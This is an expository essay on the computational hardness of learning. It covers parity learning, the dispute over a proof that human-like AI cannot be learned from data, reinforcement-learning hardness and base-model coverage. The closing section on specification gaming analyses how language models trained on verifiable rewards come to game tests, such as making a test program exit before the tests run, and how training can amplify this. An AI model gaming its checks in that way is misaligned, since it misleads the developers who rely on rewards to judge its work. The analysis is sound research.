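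Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz use the name "staircase" for targets like the second one. They define a target's leap as the largest number of new bits a learner must find at once, which is three for the first target and one for the second. In 2023 they conjectured that training time grows roughly as n to the power of the leap, or as n² if the leap is one. They proved a version of this for two-layer networks on Gaussian inputs, where training moves from one saddle to the next as the network learns each group of variables. Furman and colleagues point out that these results apply only to particular families of targets.

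Biased inputs can also supply the missing correlations. Suppose each bit is +1 three-quarters of the time, so its average is ½. The product of x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ is x₂x₃, which averages ¼. For a bit outside the hidden set, such as x₄, the corresponding average is 1/16. The positions that matter can now be identified from single-bit correlations, and the parity of three bits is easy to learn in stages. This advantage shrinks quickly for larger hidden sets, because each extra bit halves both averages.

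### Labels for the intermediate steps

If the target has no useful partial correlations, a teacher can add them by labelling intermediate results. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this with groups of small images, each showing a straight line. The final label depended on whether the number of downward-sloping lines was even or odd. One network trained for 20,000 steps on the final label alone, while another trained for only 2,500 steps on both the final label and the slope of each line. The first network fell further behind as the number of images grew, until it made no progress.

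The same idea works for a parity with a large hidden set. Suppose the training data gives the running parity after each hidden position, in order. Each running parity equals the previous one multiplied by the bit at one unknown position. With 100 positions there are at most 100 candidates, and the right one matches perfectly. A hidden set of 50 positions therefore takes at most 5,000 comparisons, although there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose such a set.

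Wies, Levine and Shashua proved in 2022 that recurrent networks can learn parities efficiently when trained on running results like these. In 2024 Kim and Suzuki proved a similar theorem for a one-layer transformer that writes out intermediate steps before its answer (a chain of thought). If the training loss includes the intermediate parities and the model receives the correct earlier steps, it learns the parity in one gradient update. They also showed that without supervision on those steps, gradient methods with limited precision need a very large number of updates.

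These theorems show that the same network and training method can fail with one set of labels and succeed with another. They do not make an unknown parity easy to discover, because whoever writes the intermediate labels must already know the hidden set.

### Inductive bias and the no-free-lunch theorem

Many functions usually fit the training data perfectly, and a learner's preference among them is its inductive bias. Gaussian elimination, for example, considers only parities. Gradient descent's bias depends on the network, its starting weights and the training procedure. Most of the perfect fits in a very large network would predict badly on new data, but Abbe and colleagues note that the ones gradient descent finds may predict well.

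The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no inductive bias is best for every possible target. Suppose a learner has seen the labels of six of the eight possible three-bit inputs. The other two inputs have four possible labellings. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right under one labelling, one right under two, and neither right under one, so it averages one right out of two. Any learner likewise averages half right on any number of unseen inputs, however much computing time it has.

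That average gives every labelling equal weight, but real tasks do not make every labelling equally likely. Almost no function on 100 bits has a short description. Programs of up to a billion bits can compute fewer than one in 2^(10³⁰) of these functions, and any task that such a program can do is among them. A learner that prefers these functions can do better than chance on all of them, though it will do worse on others that nobody is likely to need. The theorem therefore shows that learning requires some assumption about the target, but not that real tasks are impossible to learn or that all methods do equally well on them. It also concerns missing data, whereas gradient descent fails on parity even when the examples determine every label.

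Inductive bias matters for specification gaming because an unintended rule may be much easier to learn than the intended one. Suppose the label is the parity of about 50 out of 100 bits, and an extra 101st bit matches the label 90% of the time. The extra bit's correlation with the label is 0.8, while the gradient signal for the parity is around 10⁻¹⁵. Gradient descent will quickly learn to copy the extra bit and reach 90% accuracy without learning anything about the parity. Gaussian elimination would recover the exact parity from a few hundred of the same examples.

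## The disputed proof that human-like AI cannot be learned from data

No known reduction turns a hard problem into ordinary human data. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues nevertheless claim to have proved that machine learning cannot feasibly produce a system that behaves like a person. They base the proof on Hirahara's theorem about short programs. Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto replied that they had proved something much weaker.

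Van Rooij and colleagues were responding to claims that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, is inevitable and close. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists in principle. Their theorem is about whether training on examples of human behaviour can produce such a program.

### Dr. Ingenia's problem

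The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any machine learning method, present or future, at no cost. Ingenia's data are pairs of a situation and a behaviour, drawn from a distribution D of what people might do in different situations. Unlike text scraped from the internet, the data have no measurement errors or sampling bias.

A program succeeds in a situation s if it outputs any behaviour that a person might show there. Call the set of such behaviours B_s and the set of all possible behaviours B. If there are 1,024 possible behaviours and 64 of them are human-like in a given situation, a random choice succeeds 6.25% of the time. The formal problem, AI-by-Learning, gives Ingenia a number K and a way to sample from D. The task is to find a program A, no longer than K, such that

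Pr[ A(s) is in B_s ] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

n is the length of a situation in bits, and ε(n) can be any non-negligible amount. An amount is non-negligible if it is at least 1/n^d for some fixed d once n is large. With n = 100 and ε(n) = 1/n, a program that succeeds 7.25% of the time is good enough. Ingenia's method is also allowed to fail on most runs, as long as its chance of success is non-negligible.

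K stands for the memory available to store the program. Ingenia can buy more memory, which raises the limit to K′. According to van Rooij and colleagues, anyone who expects machine learning to produce AGI assumes the method will keep working as K′ grows.

The theorem still applies if every candidate program runs in polynomial time. The difficulty therefore lies in finding the program, and it would remain even if human thinking required little computation.

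### The reduction

The proof starts from the problem that Hirahara proved NP-hard, which van Rooij and colleagues call Perfect-vs-Chance. Given a sampler and a number k, the task is to decide whether some efficient program of size at most k predicts every label (perfect) or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing (chance).

Now suppose that some efficient learning method M solves AI-by-Learning. We can use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

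1. Set K equal to k, and treat the examples as situations and their labels as behaviours. There are two possible behaviours and one is correct, so chance level is 50%.
2. Run M many times on fresh samples. Each run returns a program no longer than k.
3. Test every program on new samples and keep the most accurate one.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats chance, and "chance" if it does not.

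For example, suppose n is 1,000 and M finds a program with 50.1% accuracy once in every 1,000 runs. Then 5,000 runs have about a 99% chance of producing at least one such program. If we test each program on 40 million new examples and set the pass mark at 50.05%, the mark is more than six standard deviations from both 50% and 50.1%. In the chance case, with the constant δ in Hirahara's bound at one half, no program of size k can exceed about 50.00000003%, so all 5,000 programs will almost certainly fail.

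Every step takes polynomial time, so M would give an efficient randomised algorithm for an NP-hard problem. On the standard assumption that no such algorithm exists, M cannot exist either. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem.

### How they account for existing systems

Van Rooij and colleagues say that their theorem is compatible with many AI systems already seeming human-like. The problem may be solvable for very simple situations, but they argue that reaching the complexity of real life would take an astronomical amount of time and data. Engineers built all existing systems in a feasible amount of time, so on this view none of them has solved the problem, and their errors cannot be small.

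They argue that such systems, which they call "decoys", look human-like because people test them too leniently. They cite studies in which the resemblance broke down under stricter tests, and others in which an apparent jump in ability came from the researchers' choice of metric. They extend the conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning. They also rule out learning abilities separately and then combining them, because that would be an efficient way to learn the whole.

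The studies show that current systems differ from people, but a system can differ from people and still meet the theorem's standard, which requires performance only slightly better than chance. The standard also describes what happens as n grows without limit, so testing one system at one size cannot show whether a method meets it. For the same reason, NP-hardness does not imply a timescale. Van Rooij and colleagues call human-like AI astronomically unlikely within the next few decades, but the theorem contains no such probability and no number of years.

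They have a better argument against the word "inevitable". Claiming that a search is bound to succeed in practice requires a feasible procedure that provably finds its target, and nobody has one for AGI. Guerzhoy agrees that there is no such proof.

### Two distributions with the same name

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Guerzhoy points out that D changes meaning during the argument. It is the distribution of human behaviour in the thought experiment, but in the reduction it is whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies, provided that an efficient program can sample from it.

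Hirahara's examples consist of random bits masked with secret keys. A method that learns human behaviour well might fail completely on them. It would then not help solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so its existence would not contradict that problem's hardness.

The appendix of the 2024 paper requires M to succeed "regardless of the distribution D". Guerzhoy accepts that the reduction can work on this reading. But AI-by-Learning then becomes the problem of learning any efficiently computable function from examples, and learning theorists have known since Valiant's 1984 paper that this is infeasible under standard assumptions. He compares the mistake to calling a particular formula hard because SAT is NP-complete, when the formula might be an easy 2-SAT instance.

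To show the gap, Guerzhoy replaces "AGI" in the proof with "image recognition in ImageNet", a well-known collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, because the proof assumes only that D can be sampled efficiently. It would therefore show that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, although neural networks have done this since 2012. Because one could reply that the networks somehow succeeded at an intractable task, Guerzhoy also substitutes a much simpler one, telling whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A few lines of code can do this by averaging the pixels, yet the same argument would show that it is intractable to learn.

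Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real problem, because Ingenia works under ideal conditions. Guerzhoy answers that clean data and a low standard for success make Ingenia's task easier, but having to handle every distribution can make it harder. The real problem could therefore be easier than the idealised one.

### Obstacles to a repair

Guerzhoy thinks it still makes sense in principle to try to prove the theorem for real human behaviour, but he describes three obstacles.

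A proof about human behaviour needs a mathematical definition of "human-like". Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. Chess players follow the rules of chess, for example, and natural images have regularities at many scales. Requiring only that a distribution can be sampled efficiently is a much looser condition, since it allows distributions where people constantly produce ungrammatical strings, or where each response is a cryptographic hash of the situation. One possible shortcut is to argue that human behaviour is so varied that its distribution is almost arbitrary. Guerzhoy says that a proof of this would be very interesting, but that van Rooij and colleagues do not give one.

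The low pass mark also matters, though neither side discusses it. It was supposed to make the theorem stronger, but for human behaviour it makes the task trivial. Suppose behaviours are replies of 100 characters, stored in 800 bits. There are more than 10²⁴⁰ such strings, so even if 10³⁰ of them were acceptable in every situation, a random string would be acceptable with probability below 10⁻²⁰⁰. If "I don't know" is acceptable in one situation in a thousand, however complex the situations become, a program that always gives that reply does far better than a random string and meets the theorem's standard without any training. This would not work on Hirahara's data, where the two labels are about equally common and no fixed answer helps.

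Another possible repair is to find a part of the data that is unlearnable. People can carry out algorithms, so some human behaviour might consist of the inputs and outputs of arbitrary programs. Guerzhoy doubts that people can run arbitrary algorithms in their heads, since working memory is small. People often use pen and paper, and if the data include the written steps, learning may become easier, as it does for parities when the training data include the intermediate results.

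Leaving the steps out can make the task impossible for uninteresting reasons. For example, people can encrypt messages with a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and is never reused. No learner can predict the encrypted text if the pad is missing from the data, but nobody would conclude much about AGI from this. Guerzhoy adds that most complex algorithms people execute probably already exist as Python code, which training data could include. Anyone repairing the proof this way has to show that the unlearnable part is worth learning.

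The remaining obstacle is inductive bias. Convolutional networks learn easily from photographs because their design suits natural images, and some other design might suit human behaviour. Guerzhoy concedes that nobody knows a good inductive bias for AGI, and perhaps nobody ever will, but no one has proved that finding one is impossible. He does not count this as an error in the existing proof, because when the distribution is arbitrary, every efficient learner fails on some distribution, whatever its bias. The bias becomes important once the distribution is fixed.

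Guerzhoy concludes that van Rooij and colleagues have not shown that the structure of human behaviour makes learning it intractable. He does not claim that human behaviour is learnable, and he acknowledges that he has not shown that its structure makes learning tractable.

### How much depends on the size limit

The limit K has another problem, which neither van Rooij and colleagues nor Guerzhoy raises. The argument below is an inference from Hirahara's construction, not a published result.

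In Hirahara's hard instances, Gaussian elimination finds a parity that predicts every label, in both the perfect case and the chance case. Only deciding whether a *short* predictor exists is hard. Van Rooij and colleagues include the length limit in their formal definition of the chance case, but their informal summary says that no program at all can do better than chance, which is not true of these instances.

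The reduction needs the limit in its last step, where the test has to fail in the chance case:

| Case | Best program of size at most k | Program found by elimination |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Passes the test | Passes the test |
| Chance | Fails the test | Passes the test |

If Ingenia may return the longer program, the test gives the same result in both cases. It then no longer solves Perfect-vs-Chance, so there is no contradiction and the proof fails.

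The extra memory is modest. Writing down a parity on n bits takes n bits to mark the positions, plus a short set of instructions. Van Rooij and colleagues mention neural networks with tens of millions of parameters. Ten million parameters of 16 bits each take up 160 million bits, enough to mark the positions for a 20-megabyte example. So if Ingenia buys more memory, as the thought experiment allows, all of Hirahara's hard instances become easy.

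AI-by-Learning is NP-hard because its solver must work for every value of K, including values that are only just large enough. Developers rarely have to meet this requirement. Their computers have limited memory, but if a model fails to learn a task, they can usually try a larger one, and they do not have to find the smallest that works.

Hirahara's proof allows some slack in the limit, but too little for the program that elimination finds. More recently, Hirahara and Nanashima proved that NP is hard on average if and only if it is hard on average to approximate the length of the shortest program that fits a distribution about as well as required.

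Without K, the theorem about arbitrary distributions is probably still true, because efficient learners, whatever the size of their programs, cannot learn pseudorandom functions. But given the barrier found by Applebaum, Barak and Xiao, its proof would have to rely on cryptography instead of NP-hardness. Guerzhoy's objection would still apply, because nobody has shown that human behaviour resembles a function with a secret key.

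### The dispute since 2024

The claim has become less cautious over time. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website on language and literature, reported that February on a talk by van Rooij. In its account, learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". The abstract of the journal article, published that September, omits this qualification. When the Belgian technology news site Computable covered the article, van Rooij called it "impossible" to create AGI with human-level cognition.

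Van Rooij and Guest repeated the claim in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article for psychologists. They write that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI, and they cite the 2024 theorem as proof. They do not respond to the objection that the theorem concerns arbitrary distributions.

In that article, they mainly advise psychologists not to use AI systems in place of human participants or as theories of the mind. Part of their case does not need the theorem, because it would hold even if human behaviour were easy to learn. For instance, they point out that people could predict the tides from tables long before anyone could explain them, so a system that predicts behaviour does not necessarily explain it.

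Guerzhoy's critique has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), he sorts sceptical arguments about language models by the kind of limit they assert. He classes van Rooij and colleagues' argument as one about learnability, which holds that a program with human-level language may exist and run efficiently, but that training cannot find it from a feasible amount of data. He also credits them for stating their claim formally, because that made it possible to locate the flaw.

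The same paper gives a new argument against claims that producing human-level language is intractable. If human beings are physical systems, physical processes on Earth have already produced human-level language once. Guerzhoy concludes that anyone who assumes P ≠ NP and infers from it that this was intractable must either give up the assumption or believe that an exponentially unlikely event happened.

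Another reply uses a point that Guerzhoy himself makes against the Ingenia Theorem, that a problem can be hard in the worst case and easy in the one case that actually occurred. Evolution also did not learn by sampling the behaviour of existing humans, so its success does not directly answer the question about Ingenia. It does count against the 2024 abstract's broader claim that *creating* systems with human-like cognition is intrinsically intractable.

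### What a successful proof would need

A successful proof would have to consider a family of possible human distributions. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that some program, possibly an efficient one, generates D. For any single D, there is a learner with that program built in, even if nobody knows how to write it. The proof therefore has to specify what information a learner could not have built in, such as facts about particular people or cultures, and how the amount of this information grows with n.

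The proof would then need the missing reduction, which must turn a SAT formula or a lattice into situations and behaviours that could have come from people, without first solving the original problem. The data should also include what developers can collect, such as worked steps, explanations and computer code, because leaving these out could make learning harder than it is in real training. The pass mark would have to be high enough that stock replies fail, and the limit on the program's size would have to be no stricter than the one developers face in practice.

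Such a proof must also be consistent with children learning language and much else from the people around them. One explanation is that children start with innate structure that a machine lacks. Guerzhoy mentions this as a possible reading of a 2023 essay by Noam Chomsky and two co-authors. Innate structure is a kind of inductive bias, so the proof would also have to show that no efficient method can discover that structure from human behaviour and that engineers cannot supply it another way.

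## Hardness of maximising reward, and how a pretrained model changes it

In reinforcement learning, the learner has no correct answers to copy and must find behaviour that earns a reward. Theorists have proved that this can be as hard as satisfiability, but their proofs assume a learner that starts with no knowledge of the task. A language model starts with what it learned in pretraining, which can determine whether reinforcement learning succeeds.

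### States, policies and values

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the next state after each action, and a rule that gives the reward. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy chooses an action in each state. The value of a state under a policy π is the total reward that π collects from there on average:

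V^π(s) = average of (R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + …), starting in s and following π.

The optimal value V*(s) is the highest value that any policy achieves from s.

There are usually too many states to list, so theorists often assume that V*(s) is a weighted sum of d known numbers, called features, that describe state s. The weights are unknown but the same for every state. If a learner could observe noisy values of V* directly, it could find the weights by ordinary linear regression, which is easy. But Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022) proved in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* that, unless RP equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a good policy from rewards for every such problem, even if actions have predictable effects and each state offers only two of them.

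### A formula as a game

Their reduction starts from Unique-3-SAT, which is 3-SAT restricted to formulas with at most one solution. The three-clause formula from the first section has two solutions, and adding a fourth clause removes one of them:

(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃) and (not x₂ or not x₃) and (x₁ or x₃)

If we write 1 for true and 0 for false, the only solution left is 101.

The reduction turns this formula into a game. A state consists of an assignment and the number of flips so far, and the game starts at 000. In each state, the learner gets the first clause that is false and has to flip one of its variables:

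| Assignment | Variables that differ from 101 | First false clause | Possible next assignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 2 | x₁ or x₂ | 100, 010 |
| 100 | 1 | not x₁ or x₃ | 000, 101 |
| 010 | 3 | x₁ or x₃ | 110, 011 |
| 001 | 1 | x₁ or x₂ | 101, 011 |
| 110 | 2 | not x₁ or x₃ | 010, 111 |
| 011 | 2 | not x₂ or not x₃ | 001, 010 |
| 111 | 1 | not x₂ or not x₃ | 101, 110 |

At least one choice always leads closer to the solution, because the solution makes the false clause true and so must differ from the current assignment on at least one of that clause's variables. The learner doesn't know which one. From 000, flipping x₁ and then x₃ solves the formula, but flipping x₂ first leads to 010, where all three variables are wrong.

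The game ends when the learner reaches the solution or has made H flips. It then pays 1 with probability

g = (1 − (l + D)/(H + v))^r

and otherwise pays nothing. Here v is the number of variables, l is the number of flips so far, and D is the number of variables that still differ from the solution. The power r is adjustable, and H equals v^r. With three variables and r = 2, H is 9. Reaching 101 in two flips pays with probability (10/12)², or 69%, and reaching it in four pays with probability 44%. A game that runs out after nine flips pays with probability 3% at most.

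### Why the value is linear

The best policy always flips a wrong variable. Each of these flips raises l by one and lowers D by one, so l + D stays the same until the game ends. No policy can make l + D smaller, because one flip corrects at most one variable. The optimal value of a state is therefore g.

To see that g is linear in suitable features, write true as +1 and false as −1. Let a₁, a₂, a₃ be the current assignment and s₁, s₂, s₃ the solution. The sum a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + a₃s₃ gains 1 for each variable that agrees and loses 1 for each that differs, so D is (3 − sum)/2. Substituting this into g gives

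V* = (21 − 2l + a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + a₃s₃)² / 576.

Multiplying out the square produces seven terms. Each is a feature, which we can compute from the state (such as 2a₁a₂/576), times an unknown weight, which depends only on the solution (such as s₁s₂). At the starting state the terms add up to 400/576, the same 69% as before. With v variables and power r, we need at most about 2v^r features.

### From a learner to a SAT solver

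We can run almost all of this game without knowing the solution. The formula gives the false clauses and the features, and D is zero at the solution, so we can compute the reward there too. Only the reward after H flips depends on an unknown D. Kane and colleagues' simulator gives no reward in that case, which almost never changes what an efficient learner observes. With 100 variables and r = 4, a game that runs out of flips gives a reward with probability at most about 10⁻²⁴, so even a trillion such games would almost certainly produce none.

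The best policy, however, reaches the solution quickly and almost certainly receives the reward. Any policy whose value is within ¼ of the optimum must therefore reach the solution. To solve a formula, we run the learner on the simulated game, follow the policy it returns and check the final assignment. If the formula has a solution, this procedure finds it with probability at least 7/8. If it has none, no assignment passes the check, so the procedure never wrongly answers "yes".

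A learner that runs for longer can play more games and might eventually see one of the rare payments. But as r increases, the number of features grows only like v^r, while the probability of payment shrinks roughly like v^(−r²). So for any learner whose running time is a fixed power of the number of features, some r makes payments so rare that the learner is unlikely to see one.

An efficient learner would thus give an RP algorithm for Unique-3-SAT. Valiant and Vazirani proved in 1985 that such an algorithm would yield one for SAT in general. Their method adds random parity constraints to a formula, which often removes all but one of its solutions.

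This hardness comes from limited computing time, not from lack of data. Du and colleagues showed in 2021 that when the optimal values are linear in the features, the number of samples needed is polynomial in the number of features, however many states there are. In the game, a learner with the formula and unlimited computing time could find the solution by trying every assignment, without collecting any rewards. In the SAT-based class of Blanc and colleagues, too, a learner can have enough information to find the answer but be unable to compute it in time.

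### Exponential bounds and richer assumptions

Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023) used a stronger assumption, the randomised exponential time hypothesis, in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. They proved that the running time must grow exponentially in roughly the fourth root of the number of features or of the game's length, whichever is smaller. The best known algorithms take time exponential in the number of features or in the square root of the length, so a gap remains.

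In each round of the new game, the learner has to flip variables from false clauses, and the chance of payment at the end shrinks with every round. The payments that a simulator cannot compute become exponentially rare. In the earlier game they were less rare, so a learner might see some of them once its running time grew somewhat faster than any polynomial, though still far from exponentially.

These proofs require the reward to be random. Wen and Van Roy had given a fast algorithm for the case where both transitions and rewards are deterministic. If the game gave a reward of exactly g, instead of a reward of 1 with probability g, the learner could work out D from a reward of 10⁻²⁴, and D would give it a linear equation about the solution.

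One might hope that a stronger form of linearity would make learning easy. If the value function of *every* policy is linear and the learner can query a simulator in any state, efficient algorithms do exist. Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*, studied the middle ground, where the values are linear for every policy in a given set and the learner only has to do nearly as well as the best policy in that set. They obtained two results:

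| Policies in the set | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy (take the action with the highest score) | No polynomial-time algorithm | P and NP differ |
| Softmax (choose actions at random, favouring high scores) | Time exponential in roughly the cube root of the number of features | Randomised exponential time hypothesis |

In their construction, the learner sets the variables one at a time and at the end receives a reward equal to the share of clauses it has satisfied. On the four-clause formula above, 101 would score 1, 000 would score ½ and the other six assignments would score ¾. Partial credit is easy to get in general, since a random assignment satisfies on average seven-eighths of clauses with three different variables. Getting close to the best possible score is harder, and Karimi and Tan prove hardness for greedy policies when the permitted shortfall is at most 0.05. Their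 proof uses one set of features for the policies and another for the values, and it is not known whether the problem stays hard when the two sets are the same.

### Sampling from a base model

Writing a response is also a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. When the task has verifiable rewards, a program scores the finished response, for example by running tests on code or comparing a final answer with the correct one. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length, but the pretrained model, or base model, already puts most of its probability on a small share of them.

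Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, analyse how much a pretrained model helps. They treat the model as a sampling oracle, which returns a random response to any prompt. The weak oracle lets the learner sample only from the base model, while the strong oracle also lets it sample from any adjusted model in a given family. They count samples separately from reward queries, because the learner can draw many responses and submit only a few for scoring.

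Each adjusted model in their family multiplies the base model's probability for a response by an exponential of a weighted sum of that response's features. This corresponds roughly to training only the last layer of a network. The goal is to maximise average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model, and a number β sets the size of the penalty. The best model for this goal, π*, satisfies

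π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

where x is the prompt, y the response and r the reward. Coverage is then measured by the largest factor by which π* raises the probability of any response:

C = max over x and y of π*(y | x) / π_base(y | x).

Smaller values of C mean better coverage.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, and β is 0.02. Multiplying the weight of correct responses by e⁵⁰ makes π* right almost every time. A base model that is right once in 10,000 draws has a C of about 10,000 and needs 30,000 draws for a 95% chance of at least one correct response. A base model that is right once in ten billion draws has a C of about ten billion and needs 30 billion draws for the same chance. At 1,000 tokens per response, that is 30 million tokens for the first model and 30 trillion for the second, on a single prompt.

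### Why coverage limits running time

Foster and colleagues construct a problem to show that even a cleverer learner cannot avoid all these draws. The problem has one prompt and one hidden response that earns a reward. The base model nearly always gives a useless response, whose features are all zero. The features of the hidden response form an unknown direction in d-dimensional space.

The learner has three ways to find it:

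- It can keep sampling from the base model until the hidden response appears, which takes about C draws.
- It can adjust the model in some direction and sample from the result. This helps only if the direction is well aligned with the hidden one, and in a space with many dimensions a guess almost never is. Failed draws return the useless response again and give no hint about where to look.
- It can submit responses for scoring without sampling them first, but it would have to try a large share of all possible responses.

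So unless the learner uses about as many reward queries as there are responses, the number of samples must be at least of the order of

min( C, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2) ).

When β = 0.02 and there are more than about 115,000 features, C is the smallest of the three even if it is ten billion. The bound is on the number of samples, so it does not depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproven assumption. It is still a worst-case bound, since a learner might get useful hints in another problem with the same C.

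Coverage does not limit the number of reward queries in the same way. Earlier algorithms need only polynomially many queries in the number of features, whatever C is, but nobody knew how to run them efficiently. Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs few reward queries, and its computation is polynomial in C.

1. It draws many pairs of responses from the base model and compares their features. It asks for rewards only when the difference points in a direction that the pairs scored so far do not cover. There are only so many new directions, so the number of reward queries stays small even if the number of draws is huge.
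2. It fits a linear estimate of the reward to the scores.
3. It draws more responses from the base model and keeps each with a probability that rises with its estimated reward, ignoring estimates in unfamiliar directions. It has the kept responses scored, updates the estimate and repeats.

In the third step, keeping one response takes about C draws. The total number of draws is C times a polynomial in the other quantities, so SpannerSampling matches the lower bound up to that polynomial. Even after training, the policy still needs up to about C draws from the base model for each response.

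SpannerSampling is improper in much the same sense as the learners in earlier sections. Most training methods explore by adjusting the model and scoring the responses it then produces. Foster and colleagues proved that no such method can be efficient in both reward queries and running time if the randomised exponential time hypothesis holds, because choosing the right adjustment can require finding an assignment that satisfies nearly as many terms of a DNF formula as possible. SpannerSampling avoids this search by filtering the base model's own responses.

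### Rewards for single steps

Most developers use simpler methods called policy gradients, which sample a response and make it more likely if it earns a reward. In the basic version, a response that earns no reward leaves the model unchanged. If we sample a batch of 64 responses per prompt, the first model above produces a correct response in about 1 in 157 batches, and the second in about 1 in 156 million.

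Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, worked out how fast a version of this method learns. Their model also trains only a last layer, each prompt has one correct response, and some setting of the weights prefers every correct token to the alternatives by a margin γ. If the base model gives the correct response with probability α, reaching an error of ε takes about

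(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

reward queries, apart from logarithmic factors. For an error of 1%, the expression in brackets is 10,100 for the model that is right once in 10,000 draws and about ten billion for the other. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

Two starting models can differ greatly in how often they produce the correct response, even when the task and the checker are the same. Suppose the correct response is a ten-digit code. A model that picks every digit at random is right, on average, once in ten billion draws. A model that always gets six of the digits right and picks the other four at random is right once in 10,000.

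A process reward, which checks each step as the model writes it, nearly removes the difference. If the checker confirms each digit before the model moves on, guessing one digit takes ten tries on average, so a model that guesses at random needs about 100 checks for the whole code. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in their setting, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the length of the response when only finished responses are rewarded, but grows linearly with process rewards. In a small experiment, they looked at prompts where the base model's chance of success was near zero. That chance stayed near zero when the reward came only at the end, and improved when it came at every step.

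Foster and colleagues reach a similar result without process rewards, by assuming more about the best model. If its preferences for each next token are linear in features the learner can observe, and the learner can restart from any partial response, the running time depends on the coverage of single tokens rather than whole responses. The difference can be large, because a model that at most doubles the probability of each token may still have to raise the probability of a 100-token response by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. The penalty for moving away from the base model is important to the proof. It plays a role similar to that of a clear gap between the best action and the next best, which Kane and colleagues suggested in 2022 might make their problem tractable.

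### Which tasks can be trained

The complexity class of a task does not determine whether a model can learn it from verifiable rewards. The ten-digit code is trivial as a computational problem, since a program only has to store ten digits, but a model that has to guess all ten in each response will almost never earn a reward. SAT is NP-complete, but suppose a model may answer with code that the checker runs, and it writes a working SAT solver once in 10,000 responses. Training can make that response routine, and the model will then solve every formula the solver can handle, but no others.

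Researchers disagree about how much this kind of training adds to language models. According to Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, some find that it gives models new abilities, while others find that it mostly raises the probability of responses the base model already produced. They also cite work where sampling from a sharpened version of the base model, one that exaggerates its existing preferences, matched or beat reinforcement learning. These findings depend on how many responses the researchers draw. A model that is right once in 10,000 draws has about a 90% chance of giving no correct response in 1,000 draws. The test then can't distinguish it from a model that is right once in ten billion draws, though only the first would be easy to improve by training.

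Developers can also change the starting point. Foster and colleagues' lower bound concerns a single prompt, so it does not cover what a model learns from other prompts. If practice on easier codes taught the model six of the ten digits, the hard code would become a million times easier to find. More pretraining or a few worked examples could have the same effect. But C is calculated from the responses that earn the reward, whether or not they do what the designers intended.

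## Whether hardness protects a reward from being gamed

For some tasks, no efficient algorithm can find a policy whose reward is close to the maximum. This hardness protects the reward from being gamed in a few special cases, but not in general, even though an exploit is also a policy with a high reward.

### Why exploits can be easy

In the formula game of Kane and colleagues, a learner flips variables and usually gets a reward if it reaches the solution quickly. If a bug added an action that ended the game at once and gave the full reward, solving the formula would be as hard as before, but a learner that tried this action would get the reward without solving it.

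Suppose a hardness theorem applies to the proxy reward itself, and not just to the intended task. The theorem covers every policy whose reward is close to the maximum, so in that range both exploits and policies that do the task as intended are hard to find. The developer would be safe from those exploits only because the model can't do the task either.

Exploits with lower rewards may still be easy. Training reinforces whatever scores better than the model's other attempts, so an exploit only has to score higher than the model's honest attempts. If a designer wanted a satisfying assignment but rewarded the share of clauses satisfied, as in Karimi and Tan's construction, random guessing on 3-SAT formulas would earn seven-eighths of the full reward on average. A model that honestly searched for a satisfying assignment but ran out of time before answering would earn nothing.

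NP-hardness also describes a family of environments, but a developer trains on only one or a limited number of them. In any single environment, some policy has the exploit hardcoded, and a pretrained model may be close to such a policy. If its training data included code that makes a test program exit before running the tests, the model can try the same trick on any programming task, however hard.

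### A thousand gamed solutions for every honest one

Suppose a pretrained model solves a hard programming task honestly once in 1,000,000 responses and games the tests once in 1,000. If both kinds of response earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, we would expect 1,000 gamed responses for every honest solution, so about 99.9% of the rewarded responses would be gamed.

The previous section's formula for the best model π* multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β). With β at 0.02, honest and gamed responses both get a factor of e⁵⁰, so their ratio stays at 1 to 1,000. The trained model earns the reward almost every time, but only about one in 1,001 of its responses is honest. Honest solutions are still about 1,000 times as common as before training, so anyone who counted only those would think the model had improved. Coverage is also good, with C at about 1,000.

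Policy gradients can increase the ratio of gamed to honest responses. Suppose the model has one adjustable score for each kind of response (useless, gamed and honest), and training follows the exact gradient of the average reward. The score for gaming at first rises 1,000 times as fast as the score for honest solutions, because the model starts out gaming 1,000 times as often. By the time 90% of responses are gamed, there are about 95,000 gamed responses for every honest one.

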